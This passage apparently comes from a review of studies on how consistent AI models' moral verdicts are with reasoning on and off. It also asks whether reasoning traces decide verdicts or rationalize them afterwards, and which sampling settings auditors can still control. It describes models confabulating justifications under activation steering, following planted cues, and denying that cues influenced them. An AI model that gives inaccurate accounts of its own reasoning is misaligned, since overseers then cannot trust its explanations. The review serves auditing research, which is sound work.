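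The 22% to 28% figures come from the 100 unaltered posts, while the reasoning models' 19.4% comes from all 1,200 texts. It is better to compare each reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same company on all 1,200 texts. The table shows how often each model gave the same verdict under all three prompts.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Ordinary: same verdict under all three | Reasoning: same verdict under all three |
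|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 67.8% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | QwQ-32B | 59.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | o3-mini | 58.9% | 78.4% |

Only the Claude pair compares one model with reasoning off and on. Its gain of 1.4 points is smaller than the standard error of about 1.9 points that two independent samples of this size would have. DeepSeek R1 shares its base with V3 but had further training, and its gain of 2.7 points is only slightly more than one standard error. The large gain for o3-mini can't be attributed to reasoning, because o3-mini and GPT-4.1 differ in many other ways. QwQ has fewer than half as many parameters as the Qwen model in its row.

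Claude with reasoning on has results for 1,092 of the 1,200 texts, and R1 has results for 1,074. If the missing answers were mostly on difficult posts, the reasoning models' measured agreement would be too high.

The researchers report no repeated runs for the reasoning models, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the prompts. If Claude with reasoning on gave different verdicts to the same prompt on 10% of texts, a good part of its disagreement across prompts would be resampling noise. The study's only test of reasoning effort was a small pilot with o3-mini, which gave the same verdict at low, medium and high effort on 17 of 20 scenarios. Three identical runs might differ about as often (15%) on ambiguous posts, and the researchers found that the effort setting did not reliably control how much the model reasoned.

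### Why re-checking goes with instability

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 9,831 reasoning traces from the three reasoning models, out of four, that expose them. They looked for passages in which the model tests its own conclusion, for example by reconsidering a first impression or arguing the case of the person it is about to blame. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the traces, and its labels mostly matched those of human readers on a small sample.

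When a model re-checked its conclusion in its reasoning traces under all three prompts, its verdicts agreed across the prompts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it re-checked under none of them. The gap was larger for agreement between different models, which was 24.6% on the scenarios with the most re-checking and 81.7% on those with the least.

Difficult cases would produce this pattern even if re-checking had no effect, because the model re-checks them more often and the considerations on each side are nearly balanced. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that re-checking makes verdicts less stable. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and the model re-checks 20% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. Suppose also that its verdicts agree across prompts on 80% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, whether or not it re-checks. Verdicts would then agree on 40%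 of the re-checked cases and 70% of the others, because most of the re-checked cases are hard.

In this example, re-checking could raise agreement by five points on every case where it occurred and still look harmful, because verdicts on those cases would agree 45% of the time, far below 70%. The researchers think that ambiguity in the scenario triggers the re-checking. Testing whether re-checking itself affects agreement would require intervening on the same cases, for instance by cutting off a trace just before the model reconsiders and comparing the verdicts that follow with those of the full trace.

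Their evidence that re-checking depends on the scenario is unclear because the paper gives two different figures for how common re-checking is. They report that when one model re-checks on a scenario, the others do so 85.2% of the time. That would be a strong sign of clustering if 45.8% of traces contain re-checking, as the main text says. But an appendix gives the share as 85.6%, and in that case the other models re-checked no more often than usual. The correlation with instability doesn't depend on this figure, but if the higher share is right, scenarios without any re-checking would be rare and the 76.2% might rest on few cases.

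The researchers single out QwQ as a model that often re-checks its reasoning, cycling through alternatives with "but wait". It is the least stable of the four models by their overall flip rate, but it gave the same verdict under all three prompts more often than DeepSeek R1 did (64.0% against 61.3%). The models differ more in the quality of their re-checking than in the amount. Re-checking was labelled a serious attempt to test the conclusion in 50% of Claude's traces, 21.5% of R1's and 14% of QwQ's. Claude was also the steadiest of these three, but with so few models this might be a coincidence.

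### Steadier on the trolley, less steady on the footbridge

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Johannes Himmelreich repeated an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had concluded in 2025 that reasoning makes OpenAI's models more utilitarian. Their first prompt was the question "Should I pull the lever?" with a mention of the trolley problem, in which pulling the lever diverts the trolley from five people to one. Their second prompt was about the footbridge dilemma. Himmelreich tested two ordinary models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. He reversed the order of "yes" and "no", described the scenario in full, and replaced "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to".

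On the trolley problem, o3-mini answered "yes" in all 100 runs of every wording, and o3 did so in 86% to 97% of runs. GPT-4o answered "yes" in 14% of runs under the original wording and 99% when asked whether pulling the lever was permissible. Under the original wording, it refused in 21% of runs and discussed the problem without choosing in another 48%. The reasoning models' higher "yes" rate on this prompt therefore reflects how often they gave an answer. All four models usually chose to pull the lever when the prompt was clearer, and GPT-4o mini also did so under the original wording, without any reasoning.

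Under the original wording of the footbridge problem, the reasoning model o3-mini refused to answer in 86% of runs and o3, also a reasoning model, in 55%, while GPT-4o almost always answered "no". When the prompt described the scenario in full, o3-mini stopped refusing and answered "yes" 71% of the time. If a refusal counts as a separate answer, the share of each answer can be used to calculate how often two runs of the same prompt would agree.

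| Prompt | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, original wording | 32% | 100% | about 75% |
| Trolley, "Is it morally permissible" | 98% | 100% | about 94% |
| Footbridge, original wording | at least 94% | 75% | 47% |
| Footbridge, full description | at least 94% | 59% | about 35% |

The reasoning models repeated their verdicts more reliably than GPT-4o on the trolley problem and much less reliably on the footbridge. Himmelreich similarly concludes that reasoning made verdicts more robust in one dilemma and more variable in the other. These are different models, though, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The comparison does show that reasoning models don't always give steadier verdicts.

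The result also depends on how an auditor treats refusals. If the auditor discarded them, o3-mini would have 14 answers left out of 100 on the original footbridge prompt, 12 of them "no", and would seem fairly settled against pushing. With the full description, it leans towards pushing. The refusals may come from safety training or from filters outside the model, but either way they are not moral verdicts on the case.

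Himmelreich's results also show that a verdict distribution can shift while every setting stays the same. On March 5, GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt in 30% of 1,000 runs. On March 14, the same version answered "yes" in 14% of 100 runs. The gap is about four standard errors, so sampling variation is unlikely to explain it. Himmelreich suspects a change to OpenAI's safety filters but could not confirm it. A researcher who tested a model with reasoning off one week and on the next could mistake such a shift for an effect of reasoning.

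### Repeated runs of one model in both modes

Few studies have compared how often one model repeats its verdict when given the same moral prompt many times with reasoning off and on. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, comes closest. They ran seven models in both modes at a temperature of 1, with ten sessions for each version of a case about who should get a donated kidney. One patient's drinking, smoking or drug use may have contributed to the illness, and the model can choose either patient or decide at random.

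The researchers plot how consistent each configuration was but do not test whether consistency differs with reasoning on and off. The models' choices allow a partial comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit in 32.8% of answers with reasoning off and 1.7% with it on. If its other answers were all "decide randomly", two sessions must have agreed at least 97% of the time with reasoning on, but may have agreed as little as 56% of the time with it off. GPT-5.4 mini's share fell from 58.9% to 46.1% with reasoning on, and its answers stayed divided. The other five models made that choice in at most 5% of answers in either mode, so reasoning could make them only slightly more consistent.

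Reasoning had a larger effect on the models' ratings of responsibility. On a five-point scale, it raised the average rating of the patient's responsibility for the illness by 0.36 and for missing out on the transplant by 0.56. These changes in the average don't show whether the ratings became more uniform.

The design may also have made the models look steadier than they are. Each session was one long conversation, so a model could see its earlier answers when it judged the next case. When the researchers asked each question separately, the share of "decide randomly" answers fell from 83% to 64%.

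*HarvestBench* (2026) shows that reasoning can greatly change a model's choices without making them much more repeatable. It tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid driving over animals. When the instructions included a moral consideration, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 4.5% of the animals with reasoning on and 94.3% with it off. If every encounter were alike, two of its decisions would agree 91% of the time with reasoning on and 89% with it off. GPT-5 mini drove over 5.4% with reasoning on and 60.9% with it off, so its agreement would fall from 90% to 52% without reasoning. The encounters actually differ, so all these agreement rates are minimums.

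In the same test, doubling the number of reasoning tokens often made almost no difference until a model reached some threshold, and reasoning beyond that threshold had no effect. Extra reasoning made no difference for Claude Opus 4.8. Without the moral instruction, kill rates were already above 90% with reasoning on, and switching it off raised them by at most 8 percentage points.

Two other studies measure how much a model's moral answers vary, but neither compares the same model with and without reasoning. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), four models answered each scenario six times. OpenAI's o3 varied more than GPT-4o, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash varied least. *TrolleyBench* scores how inconsistently models answer dilemmas and follow-up questions. It tests the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and three other models,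 and finds middling consistency overall.

In one set of safety tests, most of the reasoning trace added little randomness to the model's decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared small open models with reasoning off and on, using prompts that they should either refuse or answer. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label when reasoning was turned on, depending on the model and the set of prompts. The paper also cut traces short and had the model continue several times from the same point. Once the model had written a fifth of its trace, two continuations led to different outcomes less than 10% of the time on average. Whether to refuse a harmful request is usually a clearer question than who was wrong in a family quarrel, so the outcome may stay uncertain for longer in traces about contested dilemmas.

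## Does the reasoning decide the verdict or justify it afterwards?

The reasoning in a trace may decide the verdict, in which case different reasoning might have led to a different verdict, or it may rationalize a verdict that something else settled. The difference matters to an auditor because a well-argued trace supports a verdict only if the argument helped to produce it. If moral verdicts become fixed as early in a trace as the refusals did in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, most of a long trace is justification for a verdict the model has already reached.

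### What repeated runs can reveal

Before a model writes the first word of its reasoning trace, it has processed only the prompt, so ten runs of the same prompt start from the same internal state, apart from small rounding differences between batches. If that state already determines the verdict, all ten runs will reach the same one. When verdicts differ between runs, the difference almost always comes from the tokens sampled during each run.

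Suppose a model is asked whether the woman who refused to buy her sister's emergency contraception did wrong. The table shows what an auditor would see, depending on what determines the verdict.

| What settles the verdict | Ten runs of one prompt | Effect of swapping in a trace that argues the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Same verdict each time, with varying reasons | None |
| One early sentence, which the rest of the trace defends | Verdicts may vary, and each matches its trace | Verdict changes if the swap replaces that sentence |
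| The weighing of reasons | Verdicts may vary, and each matches its trace | Verdict changes |
| The final draw, whatever the trace contains | Verdicts vary and often clash with their traces | None |

Resampling alone cannot show whether a model committed to a verdict early or weighed the reasons. If a trace opens with "She let her sister down", the model may be committed to "wrong" before considering anything else, and a fluent defence will follow. The trace then causes the verdict, but its arguments do not. An unchanging verdict is also ambiguous, because a model may weigh the reasons afresh in every run and reach the same conclusion each time.

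Rationalization is harder to rule out when comparing verdicts across different prompts. A rewording or a hint changes the model's internal state before the reasoning trace begins, so it can affect the verdict directly while the trace contains a different reason.

### Removing, replacing and predicting the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace affects the verdict by deleting it, by replacing it with one that supports the opposite verdict, or by cutting it partway and letting the model continue several times. They can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, before it starts to reason. A probe is a simple formula that predicts the answer from these activations. Steering means adding to them to push the model towards one answer.

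Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used all of these methods except cutting the trace partway. They tested five small open models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Three are not about morality: spotting anachronisms, working out the order of objects, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The fourth, Social Chemistry, asks whether an action is appropriate. Its items are short, and some, such as "Keeping things clean," are hardly dilemmas.

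For each model and task, the researchers took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In one test, they replaced the reasoning trace with an ellipsis and had the model answer immediately. In another, GPT-5 made small edits to the trace so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Answers changed without the trace | Answers changed by a contrary trace | Accuracy of the probe (AUC) |
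|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 0–2% | 10–38% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logic | 0–20% | 18–40% | 0.688–0.878 |

Removing the trace almost never changed a judgment about appropriateness, so the models did not need their reasoning for those questions. But the removal test probably understates how much reasoning matters on the other tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its logic answers without a trace, but in a separate comparison its accuracy was 83.2% with reasoning and 72.4% without. At least 13% of its correct answers should therefore have depended on the reasoning. The prompt in the removal test still contained worked examples with full reasoning, which Cox and colleagues say probably made the test easier.

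The replacement test can err in the other direction, because a model that follows an inserted argument may not have relied on its own. On anachronisms, for example, the models rarely needed their own trace but usually followed a misleading one.

The probe reads the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random question the model goes on to answer "yes" higher than a random one it answers "no", so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. AUC was high except on logic, where reasoning generally helped the models most.

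A high score indicates which way the model leans on each question, but it cannot explain why two runs of the same question differ, because both start from the same activations. A high score also suggests that the questions were easy for the models. If a share t of the questions were exact ties, decided by chance, the best possible AUC would be 1 − t²/2, or 0.955 with 30% ties. The Social Chemistry scores are consistent with ties on at most about 12% of questions. The result therefore covers cases where a model has a clear leaning, not the cases where an auditor expects unstable verdicts.

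### Pushing the model towards the wrong answer

The researchers then steered each model away from its correct answers by adding the probe's direction to the activations at every token it wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size, but adding large random directions also flipped up to about half the answers, as guessing would.

One steered answer shows what a rationalization might look like. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had judged "telling on people" inappropriate. Under steering, it called the action appropriate and explained that telling on people is also known as whistleblowing and is generally commendable. A language model that judged the steered traces labelled this kind of answer confabulation, meaning that the steered model invents a false premise and draws a conclusion that follows from it.

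Most steered traces did not defend their answer convincingly. In a random sample of 200, the judge found confabulation in 23.5%. Another 20% had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow, and 54% had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. Steering a model hard enough to change its answer may also damage its ability to argue, which could partly explain these weak arguments.

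Even when a model confabulates, its reasoning may still have affected the answer. Steering may have changed the reasons, which then changed the answer. Some traces have sound premises but the wrong conclusion, which suggests that steering affected the answer more directly. But Cox and colleagues were still steering when the model wrote its final answer, so they may simply have biased that token. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer.

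These models were not trained to reason at length. The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, which was trained to do so. The probe was considerably less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. They suspect that such a model works out its answer mostly within the reasoning trace. They tested only one such model, and a different steering method might have worked, but the result is a reason for caution in applying findings from small ordinary models to today's reasoning models.

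### Cues that gain or lose force when a model reasons

Moral experiments have mostly changed the prompt rather than the reasoning trace. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. They then added a cue in favour of one group and, in separate runs, a matching cue in favour of the other. Most cues were a single sentence, such as a survey result or the user's own preference. One cue was a set of three examples in which the answer favoured a particular group even though it was smaller.

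The researchers used the same method on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts. They tested five model families with reasoning off and on. Cues shifted the choice rate by an average of 15.0 percentage points in the life-saving task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating the prompts without a cue moved the rate by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points, respectively. For the life-saving task and BBQ, they ran this check only with reasoning off.

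Reasoning weakened some cues and strengthened others. In the life-saving task, it cut the effect of social pressure (the user's preference, an emotional appeal or an assigned role) by 65% on average. On BBQ, it weakened the same cues by only 5% to 26%. The effect of the three examples grew by 223% in the life-saving task and by 251% on BBQ.

These percentages refer to the logarithm of the odds, the same scale as the margin at temperature 1. Suppose a cue raises the log-odds of a choice by 1, which moves its probability from 50% to 73%. If reasoning weakens the cue's effect by 65%, the probability rises only to 59%, and if reasoning strengthens the effect by 223%, it rises to 96%.

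The effect of reasoning varies between models and cues, which the average does not show. In a comparison limited to age, gender and wealth, reasoning cut the effect of a user's preference on DeepSeek V3.2 from 2.39 to 0.76, but the effect of an emotional appeal fell only from 2.97 to 2.59.

This is some of the best evidence that reasoning influences moral choices. If a trace only defended a choice the model would have made anyway, switching reasoning on should leave the effect of each cue roughly unchanged. The traces also suggest how the examples influence the choice. Grok, for instance, noticed that the examples favoured right-handed people and then looked for a hypothesis under which right-handedness would be worth more. That search is a kind of rationalization, but it appears to help produce the choice.

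The evidence is still not conclusive. Switching reasoning on can change the model's state before the first word of the trace, so the setting might affect the verdict independently of the reasoning text. The researchers also left out invalid answers, which may have distorted the results for the examples. With reasoning on, Qwen3 235B gave no valid answer in 61.3% of cases when the examples favoured rich people and 14.6% when they favoured poor people.

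They also sorted the traces by what the model wrote about the cue. Choices shifted most when the model wrote that it would follow the cue, and the median shift was zero when it rejected the cue. Some choices shifted a lot even though the trace never mentioned the cue. Each comparison uses about eight runs with the cue and eight without, so the standard error can be as large as 25 points, and some of the large shifts may be due to chance.

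In some cases, the model's choice clearly did not follow from its reasoning trace. The researchers examined cases in which a model saved the smaller group without any cue. In 38 of them, the main reason in the trace was to save more lives. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 36 of these traces. The researchers think it confused the two options, which would mean that it attached the wrong letter, A or B, to its conclusion.

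### Why a denial says little about the trace

Some cues backfired, moving choices significantly in the opposite direction. Backfires made up 17.7% of the significant effects in the life-saving task and 10.5% of those on BBQ. The researchers then asked models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had worked. Where a cue had backfired, 78% of replies identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

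This figure doesn't cover reasoning traces, because the researchers questioned only models with reasoning turned off. Of the 5,200 replies, 5,100 came from GPT-5.2 and 100 from DeepSeek V3.2, which admitted the effect in 92 of its replies. Blandfort and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as lacking insight into its own contrary reaction.

Many of the denials could still be true. A backfire is a change in the rate across many runs, and most of the individual choices may have stayed the same. GPT-5.2 chose to save the old in 42% of cases without a cue and in 26% when the user expressed a preference for saving the old. If the cue only ever pushed choices away from the old, it changed 16 in every 100, and a denial would be correct in the other 84. One of the quoted denials gives saving more lives as the reason for choosing three people over two, and the model might well have made that choice without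 any cue.

The BBQ results are better evidence that these reports are reconstructions. GPT-5.2 denied being affected in 75.4% of replies where the cue had backfired, but in only 20.9% where it had worked as intended. The model may be comparing its choice with the cue and inferring an influence when the two match, which it could do without any access to how it reached the choice.

Even if every denial were false, a trace could still have decided the verdict, just as a person can choose something by deliberating and still misreport why they chose it. To learn whether the trace mattered, the auditor has to change it and see whether the verdict changes.

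### Lofty reasons and ordinary choices

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing the quality of a model's reasons with its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug that would save his wife. Other language models sorted more than 600 responses into Kohlberg's six stages, which divide each of his three levels in two. They placed 86% in stages 5 and 6, where people reason from abstract principles. About 20% of human reasoning falls there, and about half falls in stage 4, which emphasizes rules and social order.

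The models' stages of moral reasoning hardly varied with the dilemma or the prompt. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism. They propose that training with human feedback teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that usually produces it in people.

The vocabulary may come from imitation, but a model could still use it to reach decisions. Two responses at the same stage can also reach different verdicts, one by appealing to the wife's right to life and the other by appealing to the universal duty not to steal. A constant stage therefore does not show that the model ignores the details of a dilemma.

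The researchers also compared the stage of each justification with the choice that came with it, and found a fairly strong association (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). We would expect a strong association whether the reasoning decided the verdict or justified it afterwards, because a competent rationalization fits its verdict as well as a deciding argument does.

In some models, the researchers found reasons from stages 5 and 6 alongside choices they considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. They call this moral decoupling and treat it as a logical failure. The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and people at any stage may decide for or against stealing the drug. If the mismatch is real, it counts as much against the view that models rationalize their choices as against the view that their reasoning decides them, because a model that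 tailored its reasons to its choice should not produce a mismatch.

The mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B with reasoning, which fits the idea that training a model to reason ties its choices more closely to its reasons. But it was among the largest in GPT-OSS 120B, the larger version of the reasoning model that Cox and colleagues found hard to steer.

### Reasons given before and after a decision

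If models rationalize, the reasons they give after a choice might differ from those they give while making it. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, using 640 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They prompted models to give reasons either before or after deciding. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each reason as being about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, or duties, such as treating everyone equally.

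| Order | Reasons about outcomes | Reasons about duties | Score for saving the larger group (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.79 |
| Decision first | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0.64 |

The shares follow from the average gap between the two kinds of reason, which was 0.052 when reasons came first and 0.230 when they came last. These averages support a shift towards outcomes when the explanation follows the decision, as the paper's abstract states. They don't support the abstract's other claim, that reasoning before the decision favours duties, because the reasons were then almost evenly balanced. Only the dilemmas about gender and social status leaned towards duties.

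The lean towards duties is also not typical of models trained to reason. In five of six pairs, the reasoning model's trace gave more weight to outcomes than the reasons from a similar ordinary model told to think step by step. Switching on reasoning mode in Qwen3 32B moved the gap from −0.23 to −0.01.

Samway and colleagues suggest that when models decide first, they rely on associations from training and then construct a justification based on outcomes. However, the two prompts also led to different decisions, so the explanations may differ because they defend different choices. A model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals can hardly justify this by the number of lives saved, but it might cite the doctor's future contribution, which is also a reason about outcomes. A fairer test would compare explanations only in cases where the model made the same choice under both prompts.

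The change in decisions is more informative. Models that gave reasons first saved the larger group more often, which suggests that what a model writes first influences its decision. But changing a prompt's layout can also change verdicts without adding any reasoning, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found.

The researchers also found that, across models, reasons given before a decision were more closely associated with the tendency to save the larger group than reasons given afterwards. They do not claim that the reasons caused the decisions. A model's general preference for saving more people could produce both, and comparing models cannot show whether changing one model's reasons would change its verdict.

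### Traces that change ethical framework

A reasoning trace that keeps changing its moral basis might look like a search for any argument that will do. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, measured these changes in GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on 1,200 moral questions. They had each model reason in four steps, and another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical frameworks. The top-scoring framework changed from one step to the next 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only about one trace in six.

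This measure exaggerates the switching. An even split would give each framework 20 points, and the leading framework in a step often received only about 35, so a small change in emphasis could count as a switch. The prompt also encouraged switching by telling the model to consider several perspectives in the third step, where all three models turned towards weighing costs and benefits.

It is unclear whether the switches were justified. The scoring model rated the justification of each switch from 0 to 1, and traces without a switch automatically scored 1. Llama averaged 0.191, and 17.7% of its traces had no switch, so the scoring model found almost none of its switches justified. Human annotators, however, endorsed 94.4% of the switches they judged. Neither result shows whether a model weighs several considerations or collects arguments for a verdict it has already reached. Madur's finding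 that framework labels change more often than verdicts is ambiguous in the same way.

One experiment in the study comes closer to testing whether the reasoning affects the verdict. Six OpenAI models answered 100 questions, either choosing their own frameworks or following one that the prompt imposed. When they reasoned in four steps, imposing a framework reduced agreement with the benchmark's answers from 60.8% to 53.4%. When they answered freely, agreement was almost the same either way (53.8% against 54.0%). The effect of the instruction therefore seems to depend on the written steps, which is hard to explain if they only justify a verdict the model has already reached. But agreement with the benchmark doesn't show whether the model reasoned, and the instruction may itself tell the model to judge differently.

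The researchers also tried to persuade models to change their answers. They succeeded in 88.3% of attempts when the trace had switched frameworks and in 68.3% when it had not. As in the re-checking analysis, hard questions may cause both the switching and the changed answers, so this difference does not show that switching weakens a verdict. The test also used only 20 traces of each kind.

### Experiments that would separate the hypotheses

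Apart from the Social Chemistry task, none of these studies edited a reasoning trace on a moral question and then measured the verdict. Four experiments would give clearer answers.

An auditor can exchange traces between prompts with and without a cue. Suppose a model chooses option A in 50% of runs without a cue and in 80% with one. The auditor inserts the traces from the runs with the cue after the prompt without it and asks for the verdict, then does the reverse to complete the table. The table's figures are invented.

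| | Trace from runs without the cue | Trace from runs with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the cue | 50% choose A | 74% choose A |
| Prompt with the cue | 56% choose A | 80% choose A |

Here, 24 points of the cue's 30-point effect come through the trace, and the other 6 come directly from the prompt. If the figures were reversed, the traces would be mostly rationalization. With 200 traces in each cell, the standard error of a difference between cells is about 5 points, which is small enough to tell these patterns apart. The auditor has to cut off each trace before it states a verdict, because otherwise the model may copy that verdict. Traces that mention the cue need separate treatment, because they carry the cue into the other prompt.

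An auditor could find when the verdict becomes fixed by resampling from several points in the reasoning. For one dilemma, they could take 20 reasoning traces, cut each at five places and continue 20 times from each cut, for 2,000 runs in all. If 60% of full runs end in "permissible" but 95% do after a particular opening sentence, that sentence largely settles the verdict. It may still contain a real reason, so the auditor has to read it and then change it to see whether the verdict changes.

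In the sister case, one edit could remove from the trace the fact that the sister is an adult, and another could remove a detail with no moral weight, such as the shop's layout. If both edits flip the verdict equally often, the model is responding to the disturbance itself. If only the edit about her age flips it, that reason mattered. To distinguish these cases, the auditor has to compare many continuations of each version of the trace.

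With an open model, researchers could also steer the activations only while the model writes the trace, or only when it gives its answer. If steering only during the trace changes the verdict, the effect must have come through the trace or the internal state behind it, because the steering stopped before it could directly bias the final token. Putting the steered trace into an unsteered run would then show whether the words alone are enough to change the verdict.

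The choice of cases could determine the result of all four experiments. If a model gives the same verdict with and without reasoning, its reasoning will tend to look like rationalization because there is no difference in verdict to explain. The most useful cases are the few where reasoning changes the verdict and those where repeated runs give different verdicts. As with Madur's disputed cases, the auditor should pick these cases from one batch of runs and test them on another.

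## Which of these settings can an auditor control on current models?

In April 2026, Madur could run only three of five models at a temperature of zero. Anthropic did not allow zero with extended reasoning on, and OpenAI's interface used a default above zero. Madur also had to leave out Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview because its lowest reasoning level was "low", which left no near-zero reasoning setting for comparison.

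### Temperature is disappearing

Anthropic has since removed the temperature setting from newer models. In October 2025, it told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 returned an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k value, according to a developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* The software developer Willison reports in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* that Sonnet 5 also dropped all three settings.

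OpenAI's reasoning models have a similar limit. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* sampled ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at temperature 1 between June and August 2026 and notes that the services for reasoning models reject other temperatures.

On some models, an auditor can no longer turn reasoning off either. Amazon Web Services, which sells access to Claude, lists four such models in its guide *Adaptive thinking*: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1.

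| Model | Can set | Cannot set | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Temperature or top-p; reasoning on or off | Temperature and top-p together | Anthropic, October 2025; *Decomposing Yes-No Bias*, August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reasoning off, effort or a token budget | Temperature zero with extended reasoning | Madur, April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reasoning off or effort | Temperature, top-p, top-k, token budget | *Anyone else hit breaking changes*, April 2026; AWS |
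| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reasoning off or effort | Temperature, top-p, top-k | Willison, mid-2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Effort | Reasoning off, token budget | AWS, September 2026 or later |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | Effort, including none | Temperature other than 1 | *Decomposing Yes-No Bias*, August 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Temperature, including zero; reasoning level | Reasoning fully off | Madur, April 2026 |
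| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Reasoning level of "low" or above | Reasoning level of "minimal" | Madur, April 2026 |

The OpenAI and Google rows come from research that ended in August, and either company may have changed its rules for later models. Anthropic's *Migration guides* has separate instructions for Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so an auditor has to check the settings again at every release.

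When the temperature is fixed at 1, an auditor can still estimate the model's own verdict distribution, but can no longer see which verdict greedy decoding would give or test whether the majority verdict changes with temperature.

### Software between the auditor and the model

Many researchers reach models through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to several providers. OpenRouter ignores a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7 and returns no error. An auditor who asked for zero would get answers sampled at the default temperature and might report their variation as the noise floor at temperature zero. OpenRouter also ignored its effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026. Anyone who used that setting to compare "low" with "high" effort on those models before then was sending the same requests in both conditions.

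An auditor can check for this by asking a question on which the model's one-word answers are known to split, say 70% to 30%. At temperature zero, ten runs should give ten identical answers, because ordinary rounding differences are too small to change the answer when the margin is that wide. At temperature 1, ten identical answers would occur only about 3% of the time.

Command-line programs for developers can add text to the prompt. In its default configuration, Anthropic's program added 17,766 characters of software engineering instructions and declarations of 30 tools to each moral question. OpenAI's added 21,335 characters and eight tools. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* compared answers collected through such programs with answers from direct requests. The share of readable answers differed by 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off, but by 0.2 points for GPT-5.5. The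 two sets of answers came from different dates, so the added text may not explain the whole difference.

### What reasoning effort controls

Effort is a label, such as "low" or "high", that influences how much a model reasons before it answers, while a token budget caps that reasoning. Anthropic is replacing budgets with effort. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject budgets, and AWS warns that a future release will remove budgets. In the newer "adaptive" mode, the model can skip reasoning on a given request, and the effort level affects how likely it is to do so.

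Effort is not a substitute for temperature. Temperature does not change the model's scores, but effort changes the text that comes before the verdict, so it can shift the verdict distribution in any direction. An auditor who knows the distribution at one effort level cannot calculate it at another.

At low effort, models often don't reason. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote some reasoning in about 40% of calls at that setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 in under 1%. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven, though those requests also set the effort to low. At maximum effort, it typically used 656.

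Companies define the reasoning-effort labels for their own models, so the same label can mean different amounts of work. In Madur's test, Gemini 3 Flash set to "low" wrote about six times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.5 set to "medium". The scale can also change between versions of one model. According to OpenRouter, Opus 4.7 added "xhigh" between "high" and "max". Even equal token counts would not mean equal computation, because a larger model does more arithmetic per token.

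More reasoning effort does not steadily reduce a bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* measured how much more often a model endorsed an action when endorsing it required answering "yes" rather than "no". For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was 1 percentage point with no reasoning, 19 points at low effort and 11 at high effort. The confidence intervals for low and high effort overlap, so the drop between them could be chance. But an audit at only one level would have missed either the bias or its near absence without reasoning.

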